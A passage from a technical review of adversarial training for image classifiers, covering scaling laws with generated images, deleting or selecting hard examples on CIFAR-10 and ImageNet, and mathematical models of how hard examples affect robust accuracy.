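$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}}+E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\eta}$$

The other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but only better images shrink the third, which sets a floor on the loss. That floor is 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for perfect images. For images with an FID of 6.79, it would be roughly 0.65. With 10²⁵ FLOPs, several thousand times the compute of the 73.71% network, the predicted loss at an FID of 1.76 is 0.61, close to the floor of 0.56.

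When the formula's output is converted into accuracy, it levels off near 90% even with unlimited perfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, but this figure deserves little trust because it is extrapolated over almost nine orders of magnitude. There is separate evidence that accuracy has a ceiling.

That support comes from a small human study. The 73.71% network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to classify these altered images. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the misclassified images invalid, meaning the labelled object was no longer recognisable. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice.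 Excluding the invalid images would raise the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

People in the study often disagreed with the labels of attacked images, which supports the suspicion that attacks make the labels of some hard images wrong. However, the study was tiny, and its participants knew its purpose. It used test images, but Bartoldson and colleagues mention preliminary results in which the attacks used during training also produce invalid images. More data of the same kind would not fix this, because some of the new images would be borderline too.

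Poor images make the curve flatten sooner. The formula fitted badly when it included the worst source, so Bartoldson and colleagues tried a second one, in which the data term becomes

$$\Big(\frac{B}{D}+(Q\cdot\mathrm{FID})^{\kappa/\beta}\Big)^{\beta}$$

As *D* grows, *B*/*D* approaches zero and the term levels off at $(Q\cdot\mathrm{FID})^{\kappa}$ instead of zero. Beyond that point, more images from the same generator add nothing. Image quality also changes the best way to spend a compute budget. Ten times the compute is best spent on a network 3.6 times as large and 2.7 times as many images when the images are good (FID 1.76), but on a network 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as many images with the worst ones.

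### Separating the causes of the gains

Most of the main results reflect several changes at once. In the first table of networks, for example, the network trained on 50 million images was also much larger than the one trained on 20 million. A few comparisons come closer to isolating one cause, including two from *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation*, in which Nieth, Altstidl and colleagues trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet on small sets of either all real or all generated images.

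| What differs | First run | Second run | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real or generated images | 50,000 photographs | 50,000 generated | 54.19 → 53.32 |
| Number of distinct images | 50,000 generated | 100,000 generated | 53.32 → 56.34 |
| Passes over the same images | 1 million, 400 epochs | 1 million, 800 epochs | 63.35 → 63.96 |
| Distinct images and length of training | 1 million, 800 epochs | 20 million, 2,400 epochs | 63.96 → 67.31 |
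| Network size against data, at equal compute | 267 million weights | 79 million weights, more images | 70.69 → 71.59 |

A generated image is almost as useful as a photograph. Doubling the number of generated images added three points, although the model trained on the larger set probably also received more weight updates.

Repeating the same images soon brings little further gain. In the set-up with 1 million generated images, they make up 70% of every epoch and the original photographs 30%. In 400 epochs the network sees each generated image about 14 times and each photograph about 120 times. Showing every image twice as often added only 0.61 points. If each further doubling added the same amount, tripling the length of training would account for about one of the 3.35 points gained in the move to 20 million images, and the new images would account for the other two or so.

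A network can be too small or too large. Bartoldson and colleagues found that Wang, Pang and colleagues' best network was too large for the number of images it trained on. A network with less than a third of the weights, trained on more images with the same compute, scored almost a point higher. A network half the best size needs only about 10% more compute to reach the same predicted loss.

The perturbation budget is the least explored of the possible limits. Nearly all of these studies trained at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and none reports how the benefit of extra data changes with the training budget. Varying the budget at test time provides some evidence. Moving from 1 million images and 400 epochs to 20 million images and 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy by 1.76 points against attacks of 2/255 and by 3.96 points against attacks of 8/255. There was less room for improvement at 2/255 because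 the network trained on 1 million images already had a robust accuracy of 86.62%.

### When extra images do not help

On ImageNet, extra generated images made two networks more robust to the kind of attack used in training, but made one of them less robust to another kind. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained networks against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255, with and without 4 million generated images. With the extra images, robust accuracy against the ℓ∞ attack rose from 49.40% to 54.34% for ConvNeXt-B and from 51.62% to 54.88% for a vision transformer. Against an ℓ2 attack, which neither network had trained on, ConvNeXt-B improved from 40.01% to 43.54%, but the transformer fell from 53.26% to 50.75%. The 50.75% figure varied by about one point between runs, so the fall is probably real. Nobody has explained why only the transformer lost robustness.

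Adding too few extra images can also do harm. When Ghosh and colleagues added a random 5,000 of the 500,000 photographs to CIFAR-10, standard accuracy fell from 84.9% to 83.2%. Robust accuracy changed little, rising from 49.2% to 49.8% under AutoAttack and falling from 55.4% to 54.5% under PGD. A likely reason is that a small extra set fills a large part of every batch, so the network sees the same few images repeatedly.

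Training with more data takes longer to reach peak robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked at about epoch 75 without extra data, about epoch 100 with 10% of the extra photographs, and about epoch 185 with all of them. Stopping early can therefore eliminate the benefit of the extra data. With 1 million generated images and a learning rate that fell along a cosine curve, the network had only 48.6% robust accuracy at epoch 100, slightly less than with no extra images. With a stepwise schedule, it had 55.9% at the same epoch.

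None of these experiments added images unrelated to CIFAR-10's ten classes. Carmon and colleagues chose images that resembled CIFAR-10, and the diffusion models were trained on CIFAR-10 or similar data. Bartoldson and colleagues came closest to testing unsuitable images when they used poor generators, which produced imperfect images of the right classes.

Huang and colleagues doubt that realism is the most important quality of generated images. They point to earlier work in which generated images were easier to classify than real ones. In their own experiments, networks trained with generated images needed 11 independent directions in their internal features to classify pictures, instead of 14. If easiness matters, adding generated images may work partly like deleting hard examples, because it lowers the share of hard images in each batch. This idea is compatible with the finding that a lower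 FID helps. A direct test would compare equally realistic sets of different difficulty.

### Deleting hard images from a set of a million

If extra data and deletion work in similar ways, deletion should add little once data is plentiful. Maroto and Frossard (2024) tested this in *PUMA* with CIFAR-10 plus 1 million images generated by EDM. They trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES for 400 epochs. They scored each image's difficulty as the fraction of epochs in which an adversarially trained network misclassified the unperturbed image (its average 0-1 loss). That network misclassified the hardest 12% of images in every epoch and the easiest 22% in fewer than 2% of epochs. Every epoch contained 50,000 images regardless of how many they had deleted, so deletion did not reduce the number of weight updates.

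| Deleted | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.87 ± 0.10 | 58.57 ± 0.08 |
| 22%, at random | 87.64 ± 0.04 | 58.27 ± 0.05 |
| Hardest 12% | 86.05 ± 0.10 | 58.40 ± 0.19 |
| Easiest 22% | 88.87 ± 0.10 | 57.40 ± 0.17 |
| Easiest 22% and hardest 12% | 87.13 ± 0.10 | 58.39 ± 0.22 |

Deleting the hardest images changed robust accuracy by less than the variation between runs, but lowered standard accuracy by 1.82 points. Random deletion removed nearly twice as many images, so the 0.13-point difference between the two is not evidence that deleting hard images is better than deleting images at random.

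Maroto and Frossard also plotted accuracy throughout training, deleting different shares of the images. For the first 100 to 150 epochs, deleting the hardest images gave better robustness than random deletion. After that it gave worse robustness, and by the end of training the gap was larger when they had deleted more images. Standard accuracy was lower at every stage.

They attribute the early benefit to the network not having seen enough new images yet, but this does not fit the numbers well. Each epoch draws about 35,000 images at random from the generated million, so after 100 epochs the network has processed about 3.5 million images, including repeats, and has seen roughly 97% of the set at least once. After that, it mostly sees repeats. Hard images may instead hinder training while the learning rate is high and the network is still learning the basic classes, then become useful later.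 Restoring the deleted images at different epochs would test this.

The disappearance of robust overfitting probably matters more. On the original photographs, the clearest effect of deletion was to prevent this overfitting, but Nieth et al. and Maroto and Frossard both cite earlier findings that large sets of generated images prevent it without any deletion. Deletion then has little overfitting left to prevent, but it still removes images that help standard accuracy.

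In the last row of the table, however, deleting the hardest images did help. After Maroto and Frossard had deleted the easiest images, deleting the hardest as well raised robust accuracy from 57.40% to 58.39%. Removing the easy images alone had raised the share of images that are always misclassified from 12% to about 15%. So hard images can still do harm in a set of about a million, and the amount of harm seems to depend on how many easier images accompany them. Maroto and Frossard attribute this harm to images whose true class changes under attack, and support their explanation with a simple mathematical model. Their method, PUMA, deletes the easiest images but weakens the training attack on those near the boundary.

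Their choice of attack leaves some doubt about small differences. They measured robustness with the Carlini and Wagner attack, which uses the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes, rather than with AutoAttack. Switching from PGD to A3 moved Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result by about one point in favour of deletion. A shift a fifth that size would turn the 0.17-point loss here into a small gain, but it would not reverse the loss in standard accuracy.

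### Favouring extra images near the boundary

Ghosh and colleagues wanted to keep only 10% or 20% of the extra images, and expected those near the decision boundary to be the most valuable. They compared two ways to find these images. The simpler one selects the images that an ordinary classifier labels with the least confidence.

The other method uses the classifier's second-to-last layer, which turns each image into a list of numbers. A program groups these lists into clusters and measures how far each image lies from the two nearest cluster centres. An image at distances of 3.0 and 3.1 is almost halfway between two clusters, so it probably lies near a boundary, while one at distances of 1.0 and 4.0 probably does not. The results below are for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

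| Extra images kept | Robust accuracy, photographs (%) | Robust accuracy, generated images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 49.2 |
| 20%, at random | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| 20%, by low confidence | 54.5 | 55.0 |
| 20%, by distance to clusters | 57.8 | 57.2 |
| All | 58.6 | 58.4 |

Training on a fifth of the extra images, chosen using clusters, lowered robust accuracy by only about one point compared with using all of them. It took about 15 hours, while the full set took 28.5 hours for photographs and 57 for generated images. Part of the subset's advantage comes from faster training, since the full set had not converged by epoch 100. When training on the full set was stopped at that epoch with the better schedule, robust accuracy was 57.6% with photographs and 55.9% with generated images. At equal training time, selecting images therefore raised robust accuracy by 0.2 points for photographs and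 1.3 points for generated images.

This approach is less opposed to deleting hard images than it seems, partly because the selected sets were mixtures. In the test with 20% of the generated images, the best mixture had 40% of its images near the boundary and 60% further away, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that using boundary images alone leads to overfitting. Choosing the least confident images, the closest equivalent to choosing the hardest, was barely better than chance for the photographs. The researchers suspect that this rule picks up noisy outliers. Both an image halfway between two well-formed clusters and one that no network ever classifies correctly are hard in some sense, but perhaps only the first helps to place the boundary.

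Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned a diffusion model to produce boundary images directly, rather than selecting them after generation, so it made 200,000 images instead of a million. Robust accuracy was 57.4%, and the whole process took 15.7 hours, compared with 61 hours for generating and training on the full million. At their generator's speed, one graphics processor would take 16 days to make 100 million images.

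### Estimating scores for millions of images

Because most difficulty scores require training on every image first, Nieth and colleagues scored a small set and estimated the rest. To compute their main score, dynamic uncertainty, they recorded the probability of the correct class at each epoch, took its standard deviation over ten epochs at a time, and averaged the results. An image whose probability swings between 0.2 and 0.8 scores about 0.3, while one that stays near 0.9 or near 0.05 scores close to 0.

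The method deletes low-scoring images, so it can remove both very easy images and hopeless ones. It therefore tests selecting data in general, not deleting hard examples specifically.

They computed true scores for 100,000 generated images and for the original photographs. To estimate the remaining scores, they used a separate network to convert every image into a list of numbers, then gave each unscored image the average score of its nearest neighbours (13 in the ℓ∞ experiment). They used these estimates to delete half of the 2 million generated images and trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet on the rest together with CIFAR-10.

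| How they chose 1 million of 2 million images | Standard accuracy, ℓ∞ (%) | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ (%) | Standard accuracy, ℓ2 (%) | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 90.86 | 63.13 | 94.20 | 80.79 |
| By estimated score | 91.22 | 62.29 | 94.37 | 80.89 |
| By estimated score, equal share from each class | 90.50 | 63.56 | 94.22 | 81.28 |

Selection beat random choice by 0.43 points for ℓ∞ and 0.49 for ℓ2 when classes were kept balanced, but did 0.84 points worse for ℓ∞ when they were not. By contrast, Lee and colleagues had found that ignoring class worked better when they deleted the hardest images from CIFAR-10. Nieth and colleagues do not report the spread between runs, and differences of half a point are near the smallest that single runs can detect. They also did not train on all 2 million images, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether deletion improves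 on keeping everything.

On small sets, the same kind of deletion clearly reduced robustness. Removing a quarter of CIFAR-10 by true scores lowered robust accuracy from 54.19% to 52.58%, while random deletion lowered it to 47.58%. Deleting half of the images by score gave lower robust accuracy (41.04%) than deleting half at random (44.93%). When a quarter of a set of 50,000 generated images was deleted, estimated scores gave 50.39%, lower than the 52.26% for true scores but higher than the 47.95% for random deletion.

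Schmidt, Dhungel and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation*, extended the method with a graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring images before predicting their scores. The network usually worked better than averaging neighbours' scores, but they tested it only in ordinary training. Their adversarial results repeat the figures Nieth and colleagues had already published, so these results are not independent confirmation. Their table also omits the unbalanced ℓ∞ run that did worse than random choice.

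Their error analysis points to a problem with finding hard images this way. The estimates correlated only moderately with the true scores (0.54 in adversarial training) and clustered around the average. On ImageNet, the largest errors often occurred for atypical pictures, such as those with unusual backgrounds or several objects. The difficulty of these images matters most for deletion, but they have few close neighbours from which to estimate it.

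### Language and vision-language models

The closest experiments on other kinds of model vary the amount of data or the size of the model. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 existing vision models, including vision-language models such as CLIP and SigLIP, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. On average, the attack success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower with ten times more training data and 13.4 points lower with ten times more weights. On their fitted line, the rate falls only from about 36% for the smallest dataset to 23% for the largest.

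These figures do not apply to adversarial training, because the attacks were masks, corruptions and style changes not bounded by ε, and nearly all the models were trained without attacks. Larger models also tended to be trained on more data (correlation 0.59), so the effect of data alone is uncertain. Data quality seems to matter here too. DINOv2, trained on a curated collection, had the lowest attack success rate at 10.3%, and SigLIP models nearly matched it with about 155 times as many images.

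For text, *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) reports that the robustness of search models follows a regular curve as data and model size change, but only after adversarial training. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) examines text classifiers built on the Pythia language models and cites earlier work in which larger models needed fewer adversarial examples but more compute for each round of training. The smallest classifier went through 60 rounds and the largest through 5, so model size and amount of training changed together. Neither study deletes hard examples, and the evidence on deletion comes from image classifiers.

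## Mathematical models of training with and without hard examples

Experiments can't easily show which property of hard photographs causes the harm, because the likely causes usually occur together. In a mathematical model, researchers choose what makes an example hard and can then calculate exactly how it affects training. But their definition can determine the answer, and the models below give different results for deletion largely because their definitions of hard examples differ. Unless stated otherwise, there are two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below z.

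### Hard examples without a robust feature

Lee and colleagues first ask how much influence a hard example has. They use a linear classifier with a weight vector of length 1 that outputs a probability σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For a correctly classified example at distance *d* from the boundary, the size of the gradient is roughly proportional to 1 − σ(*d*). An attack moves the example ε closer to the boundary, which raises this factor to 1 − σ(*d* − ε).

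Suppose a hard example lies at distance 1 from the decision boundary and an easy one at distance 4. In ordinary training, their gradients are 0.269 and 0.018, a difference of 0.251. In adversarial training with ε = 1, they are 0.500 and 0.047, a difference of 0.453. Lee and colleagues prove that adversarial training widens the difference whenever ε is below the average of the two distances. This agrees with their measurements of error vectors, but the hard example's greater influence could be good or bad.

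To show that it is bad, they describe each example by a list of features. The table gives each feature's average value for examples with label *y*.

| Feature | Normal example | Hard example in the training set | New hard example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust feature | ηy | 0 | 0 |
| Each of many weak features | βηy | βηy | βηy |
| Memorisation feature | 0 | ηy | βηy |

Features with a non-zero average also have random noise of variance 1. The attack can shift a feature by ε, which lies between βη and η, so it can reverse the average of a weak feature but not of the robust one. The memorisation feature resists attack on training examples but fails on new ones. Lee and colleagues based this behaviour on their memorisation tests, in which networks withstood attacks on hard images only if they had trained on those images.

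The classifier trains on *m* normal and *n* hard examples. After the attack, a weak feature contributes βη − ε on average, which is negative, so training gives it a weight of zero. The robust feature contributes η − ε in *m* of the examples and the memorisation feature contributes the same amount in *n* of them. With the total length of the weights fixed at 1, the result is

$$w_{\text{robust}}=\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}},\qquad w_{\text{weak}}=0,\qquad w_{\text{memorisation}}=\frac{n}{\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}$$

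A new normal example has no memorisation feature, so only the robust weight and the classifier's bias *b*, a constant added to every score, affect its classification. Robust accuracy on normal examples is

$$\tfrac12\Big[\Phi(\eta-\varepsilon+g)+\Phi(\eta-\varepsilon-g)\Big],\qquad g=b\,\sqrt{1+n^2/m^2}$$

Standard accuracy has the same form as robust accuracy, but without ε. By Theorem 6, both accuracies on new normal examples fall as *n* grows. By Theorem 7, standard accuracy on new hard examples rises with *n* while robust accuracy falls. According to a corollary, overall standard accuracy rises with *n* as long as *n*³ ≤ β*m*³, although the proof uses an approximation that fails when there are very few hard examples. Together, these results match the usual effect of deleting hard examples from CIFAR-10, which is higher robust accuracy and lower standard accuracy.

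This conclusion follows largely from the assumptions. By definition, a hard example has no robust feature, so training on it cannot help the classifier withstand attacks on new images. Lee and colleagues concede that in real data, normal and hard examples may not form two separate groups.

Theorem 6 also depends on the bias. The two terms in the formula are the accuracies on the two classes. A bias raises accuracy on one class and lowers it by more on the other, and this effect grows as the robust weight shrinks. If *b* is zero, *g* is zero and *n* drops out of the formula. The proof in the appendix assumes a non-zero bias, but the theorem omits this condition. Nothing in the model would produce a non-zero bias, because the two classes are equally common and mirror images of each other. The table shows robust accuracy for η = 1, ε = 0.5 and β = 0.2.

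| Hard examples in training (*n*) | Normal, b = 0 (%) | Normal, b = 0.3 (%) | Hard, b = 0 (%) | Hard, b = 0.3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.1 | 68.4 | – | 50.0 |
| m/10 | 69.1 | 68.4 | 38.2 | 49.9 |
| m/2 | 69.1 | 68.2 | 38.2 | 40.5 |
| m | 69.1 | 67.6 | 38.2 | 39.2 |

Even with a bias of 0.3, robust accuracy on normal examples falls by less than one point when half the training set is hard. With one hard example for every nine normal ones, it falls by about 0.01 points, far less than the 0.76 points that Lee and colleagues gained by deleting a tenth of CIFAR-10. The bias also causes the larger fall on hard examples. With few hard examples in training, the memorisation weight is so small that the bias puts nearly every hard example in the same class, and these predictions are right half the time whatever the attacker does.

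The model's results depend heavily on which features the attack can change. Lee and colleagues let it change only the features that an example has, so it cannot add a memorisation feature to a normal example. Real attacks can change every pixel. If the attack could change every feature in training, the memorisation feature would have an average strength of η*n*/(*m* + *n*) over the whole training set, and the attack would subtract ε from it. Training would then ignore the feature, and hard examples would do no harm, unless they made up more than ε/η of the set, which is half in this example.

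If the attack could reach the missing feature only at test time, hard examples would lower robust accuracy even without any bias. Robust accuracy on normal examples would be Φ(η − ε(1 + *n*/*m*)), which falls from 69.1% with no hard examples to 67.2% when they make up a tenth of the set. This may be closer to what Lee and colleagues have in mind, since fitting hard examples would give the attacker an extra feature to exploit. However, this assumption requires a reason why the attack in training misses a feature that the attack at test time finds.

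### Training sets of a single difficulty

Liu and colleagues define difficulty by how far apart the classes are. An example with label *y* in group *k* is

$$x=r_k\,y\,u+\text{noise}$$

where *u* is a fixed direction of length 1 and the noise has variance 1 in each of *M* dimensions. The classes overlap heavily when $r_k$ is small, so a small $r_k$ means a hard group. They train a linear classifier adversarially on *n* examples from one group, *l*, and test it on a mixture of all the groups in proportions $p_k$. The attack can move an example by a straight-line distance of ε.

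Their first theorem is that if a linear boundary can separate the training examples even under attack, adversarial training ends with the weights pointing in the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. Ordinary training leads to the same direction, because the strongest attack moves every example straight towards the boundary, reducing every margin by the same ε.

What matters next is how closely this direction agrees with *u*. Write *g* for the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for perfect agreement. A test example from group *k* then has an average margin of $r_k g$, and the attack reduces it to $r_k g-\varepsilon$. The classifier fails if the noise exceeds what is left. Theorem 2 gives the total robust error as

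$$R(r_l,\varepsilon)=\sum_k p_k\Big[1-\Phi\big(r_k\,g(r_l)-\varepsilon\big)\Big],\qquad g(r_l)\approx\sqrt{C_1-\frac{1}{C_2\,r_l^2}}$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ do not depend on ε or on the difficulty of the training group. Harder training examples have a smaller $r_l$, so the weights agree less well with *u* and the error is higher.

According to a corollary, the advantage of easy training examples grows with ε. Suppose that $r_k$ is 3 for the test examples, and that *g* is 0.9 after training on an easy group and 0.5 after training on a hard one. Without an attack, the errors are 0.3% and 6.7%, a gap of about 6 points. With ε = 1, they are 4.5% and 30.9%, and the gap grows to about 26 points. With ε = 4, however, they are 90.3% and 99.4%, and the gap shrinks to about 9 points because both classifiers nearly always fail.

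The proof excludes that last case by requiring $r_k g(r_l)$ to exceed ε for every test group. Liu and colleagues infer that this condition holds because the training examples are separable, but that concerns only the group used for training. A hard test group can still have an average margin below ε.

The model also cannot reproduce one of the main experimental results. Ordinary training on only the hardest CIFAR-10 images gave far higher standard accuracy than adversarial training on the same images. In the linear model, both kinds of training give the same classifier, so their standard accuracy would be equal. The corollary covers a stronger attack at test time but not harm done by attacks during training.

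The theorem also applies only when the number of dimensions, *M*, exceeds 10*n* log *n* + *n* − 1, where *n* is the number of training examples. For 10,000 examples, that is about 930,000 dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and with that many dimensions the theorem covers training sets of at most about 70 images.

Most importantly, deletion shrinks a mixed training set, whereas Theorem 2 compares an all-hard set with an all-easy one of the same size. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. When *M* is very large, the noise in different examples is almost perpendicular, and the trained weights are close to the sum of the examples, each multiplied by its label. The useful part of that sum is the total of the $r_i$, and the noise has length √(*nM*), so agreement with *u* is proportional to the total of the $r_i$ divided by √*n*.

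| Training set | Total of r / √n |
|---|---|
| 100 easy examples (r = 3) | 30.0 |
| 100 hard examples (r = 2) | 20.0 |
| 100 very hard examples (r = 1) | 10.0 |
| 80 easy and 20 hard | 28.0 |
| 80 easy and 20 very hard | 26.0 |
| 80 easy only | 26.8 |

In training sets of equal size, easy examples produce a better classifier than hard or very hard ones, as Theorem 2 implies. In the mixed set, deleting the 20 very hard examples improves the classifier, but deleting the 20 hard ones makes it worse. An example adds more noise than information when its *r* is below about 1.4, which is just under half the value for the easy examples.

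Liu and colleagues extend their argument to nonlinear models with a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, which limits how steeply the output can change. Here difficulty means something else again. It is $\sigma_l^2$, the variance of the label once the image is known, so a hard group is one whose labels are unpredictable. For a model with *B* weights that trains on *n* examples from group *l*, the bound is approximately

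$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\gamma}{128}\sqrt{\frac{nM}{c\,B\,\log(4WJ/\gamma)}},\qquad \gamma=\sigma_l^2+h^2-C$$

*C* is the mean squared error on the attacked training set, and *h* is the minimum shift in the output that the attack can achieve. The constant *c* describes how concentrated the data are, *W* the range of possible weights, and *J* how fast the output changes with the weights. A smooth function cannot predict partly random labels, so a model whose error falls below the level of the randomness must change its output sharply between neighbouring images. A larger ε increases *h*, and further training reduces *C*. Both changes raise the bound, which is consistent with robust overfitting appearing late in training.

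The bound gives little information about the size of the effect. For a ResNet-18 (about 11 million weights), 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and *c* = 1, the bound is below 0.03 even if γ takes its largest possible value of 2, while Liu and colleagues' upper bounds for their own networks reached the millions. The true constants could lie anywhere between these bounds. A higher lower bound for hard examples also does not prove that the constant itself is higher. The theorem equates difficulty with unpredictable labels, so it supports the view that ambiguous or mislabelled images cause the harm and does not cover clear but rare images.

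### Hard examples with correct labels

In the teacher-student perceptron model, hard examples are always correctly labelled. One perceptron (a linear classifier), the teacher, labels random inputs, and a second, the student, is trained to recover the teacher's weights from the labelled inputs. An input's margin is its distance from the teacher's boundary, and the hardest inputs have the smallest margins.

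*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) used this set-up to study deletion in ordinary training. The main quantity is α, the number of training examples divided by the number of weights. If the examples are a random sample, the student's error falls in proportion to 1/α, so halving the error takes twice as much data. As α grows, new examples teach the student less, because most of them lie far from the boundary, where the student already agrees with the teacher.

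Which examples to delete depends on how many there are to start with. When data are scarce, it is better to delete the hard examples, which lie near the boundary, because a student with only a few of them overfits them, while easy examples show roughly where the boundary runs. When data are plentiful, it is better to delete the easy examples, because the student has already learned the boundary's rough position and only hard examples can refine it. A ResNet-18 trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, with difficulty measured by EL2N, showed the same switch.

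Deleting easy examples can greatly reduce the data that training needs. If the share of examples kept is constant, the error at first falls exponentially as the reduced set grows, then returns to the 1/α rule. If the share shrinks as the original dataset grows, the error keeps falling exponentially.

Pruning by margin works only if the ranking is accurate. Sorscher and colleagues calculate margins from a briefly trained perceptron, whose weight vector is at an angle to the teacher's. With a large dataset and an angle of 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of the data brings no further improvement. At 20 degrees the limit rises to 46%, because many examples near the perceptron's boundary are far from the teacher's.

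The theory may explain why ordinary and adversarial training favour opposite deletions on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training needs more data, so 50,000 images may be plentiful for ordinary training but scarce for adversarial training. If so, deleting hard images should stop helping robustness once there are enough images, and it did stop helping in the experiment with a million generated images. This is only an analogy, because the theory doesn't include attacks.

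Maroto and Frossard added adversarial attacks to a model in which a student learns from a teacher's labels. Each input has 200 features, but the teacher uses only the first, so the input's label is the sign of that feature and its margin is the feature's absolute value. The student trains on inputs in which a single-step attack has changed every feature by ε. They measured how far the student's weights were from the teacher's.

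Without attacks, the results resembled those of Sorscher and colleagues. Only deleting hard examples helped below α = 2, while deleting easy ones was much better above it. A tiny attack of ε = 0.001 reduced the student's error by 3–4% at every α, apparently because altered inputs work like extra data.

At ε = 0.01, deleting easy examples no longer worked. Maroto and Frossard found that the student did worse than one trained on everything, and the gap grew as they used more data and deleted more easy examples. They attribute this to inputs with a margin below ε, which the attack can mislabel by pushing them across the teacher's boundary.

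Inputs with very small margins are rare before any examples are deleted. With normally distributed features, only 0.8% have a margin below 0.01. But these are the hardest inputs, so deleting easy ones increases their share of the data.

| Share of inputs kept, hardest first | Share of kept inputs with a margin below 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 2% | 40% |

When Maroto and Frossard also removed every input with a margin below ε, deleting the easy inputs again gave exponential improvement. The best training set in this model therefore contains inputs with margins just above ε. Deleting the hardest examples without regard to ε removes the mislabelled inputs but also many of these useful ones. At ε = 0.01, once data were plentiful, this method gave results similar to or worse than keeping every example.

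The model's results apply only partly to images, for two reasons. First, the model measures error in the weights, which is closer to standard accuracy than to robust accuracy. A student that matched the teacher perfectly would be about as robust as any classifier could be, but small errors spread over the other 199 features reduce accuracy more under attack, because the attacker can exploit all of them at once. Second, the true margin of every input is known in the model but not for photographs, and a rule that deletes the images networks always misclassify also removes many that the attack would never have mislabelled.

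### Deleting points that are too close together

Deleting hard examples can provably make nearest-neighbour classifiers more robust. These classifiers have no weights to train. They give a new input the label of the closest training example, or the most common label among several of the closest. A single example surrounded by another class therefore creates a small region with its own label, and inputs near that region are easy to attack.

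Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, proposed adversarial pruning, which deletes the fewest training examples needed to leave all differently labelled examples at least 2*r* apart, where *r* is the size of attack to resist. An attack smaller than *r* then cannot change the label of any remaining example, because it moves the example less than *r* from its original position and leaves it more than *r* from every example of another class.

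Suppose that *r* = 0.5 and that seven examples lie on a line, with class A at 0, 1, 2 and 5.3 and class B at 5, 6 and 7. The A example at 5.3 is less than 2*r* = 1 away from the B examples at 5 and 6. Deleting those two B examples would leave no A and B examples that close together, but deleting only the A example at 5.3 is enough.

| | All seven examples | A at 5.3 deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 3.5, 5.15 and 5.65 | 3.5 |
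| Smallest change that flips the B at 5 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Of the seven, correct without an attack | 7 | 6 |
| Of the seven, correct under an attack of 0.4 | 4 | 6 |

Deleting one example protects two neighbours from attack but loses one correct answer on clean inputs, the same trade-off as in most of the CIFAR-10 experiments. If class A also had examples at 5.2 and 5.4, the smallest deletion would instead remove the two B examples, and the A region would stay. An unusual example is therefore kept if the sample contains enough others like it.

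A program links every two differently labelled examples that are too close together, then removes the fewest examples needed to eliminate all the links. This is fast for two classes. For three or more, finding the exact minimum is computationally intractable in general, but a simple approximate method deletes at most twice as many examples as necessary.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on nine two-class datasets with *r* = 0.3 and features scaled from 0 to 1. For classifiers that use only the nearest neighbour, deletion multiplied the average change needed for a successful attack by 1.19 to 4.69. Adversarial training reduced this average on eight of the nine datasets. The averages include only test inputs that the classifier gets right without an attack, so they don't reflect any loss of standard accuracy.

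*When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) gives an example in which more data cannot replace deletion. The inputs lie on a line, and the more likely label keeps switching over distances shorter than *r*. With unlimited data, a method that aims only at standard accuracy learns every switch and has zero robust accuracy, while always giving the same answer would reach 50%. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that deleting examples by adversarial pruning, then applying a suitable nearest-neighbour method, approaches the highest possible robust accuracy as the sample grows.

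They also prove that nearest-neighbour methods don't need any examples deleted if the classes are already more than 2*r* apart. A histogram classifier, which divides the space into boxes and takes a vote in each, is not as safe because it can assign the empty gap between two classes entirely to one of them. In their example, this leaves robust accuracy at 80% no matter how much data there is, although 100% is possible.

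These results apply only partly to neural networks, because a network does not have to give each training example its own region. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also doubt that different classes lie very close together in real data. If they are right about photographs, adversarial pruning with *r* = 8/255 would delete hardly any of CIFAR-10, and the images whose removal improves networks must be hard for some reason other than being very close to an image with a different label.

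## Mathematical models in which more data makes a robust model worse

The models so far compare training sets with and without certain examples. Other models track the error as the training set grows with random examples from the same source as the test inputs. In some of them the error rises, usually on unaltered inputs while the classifier becomes harder to attack. None of these models covers extra images from an unrelated source.

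### Why robust learning needs more examples

The standard theoretical argument for collecting more data comes from *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). Its main model has two classes and inputs with *d* features. The features average θ in one class and −θ in the other, where θ is a vector with Euclidean length √*d*, so a typical entry is about 1 or −1. Each feature has random noise with standard deviation σ, which can be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$.

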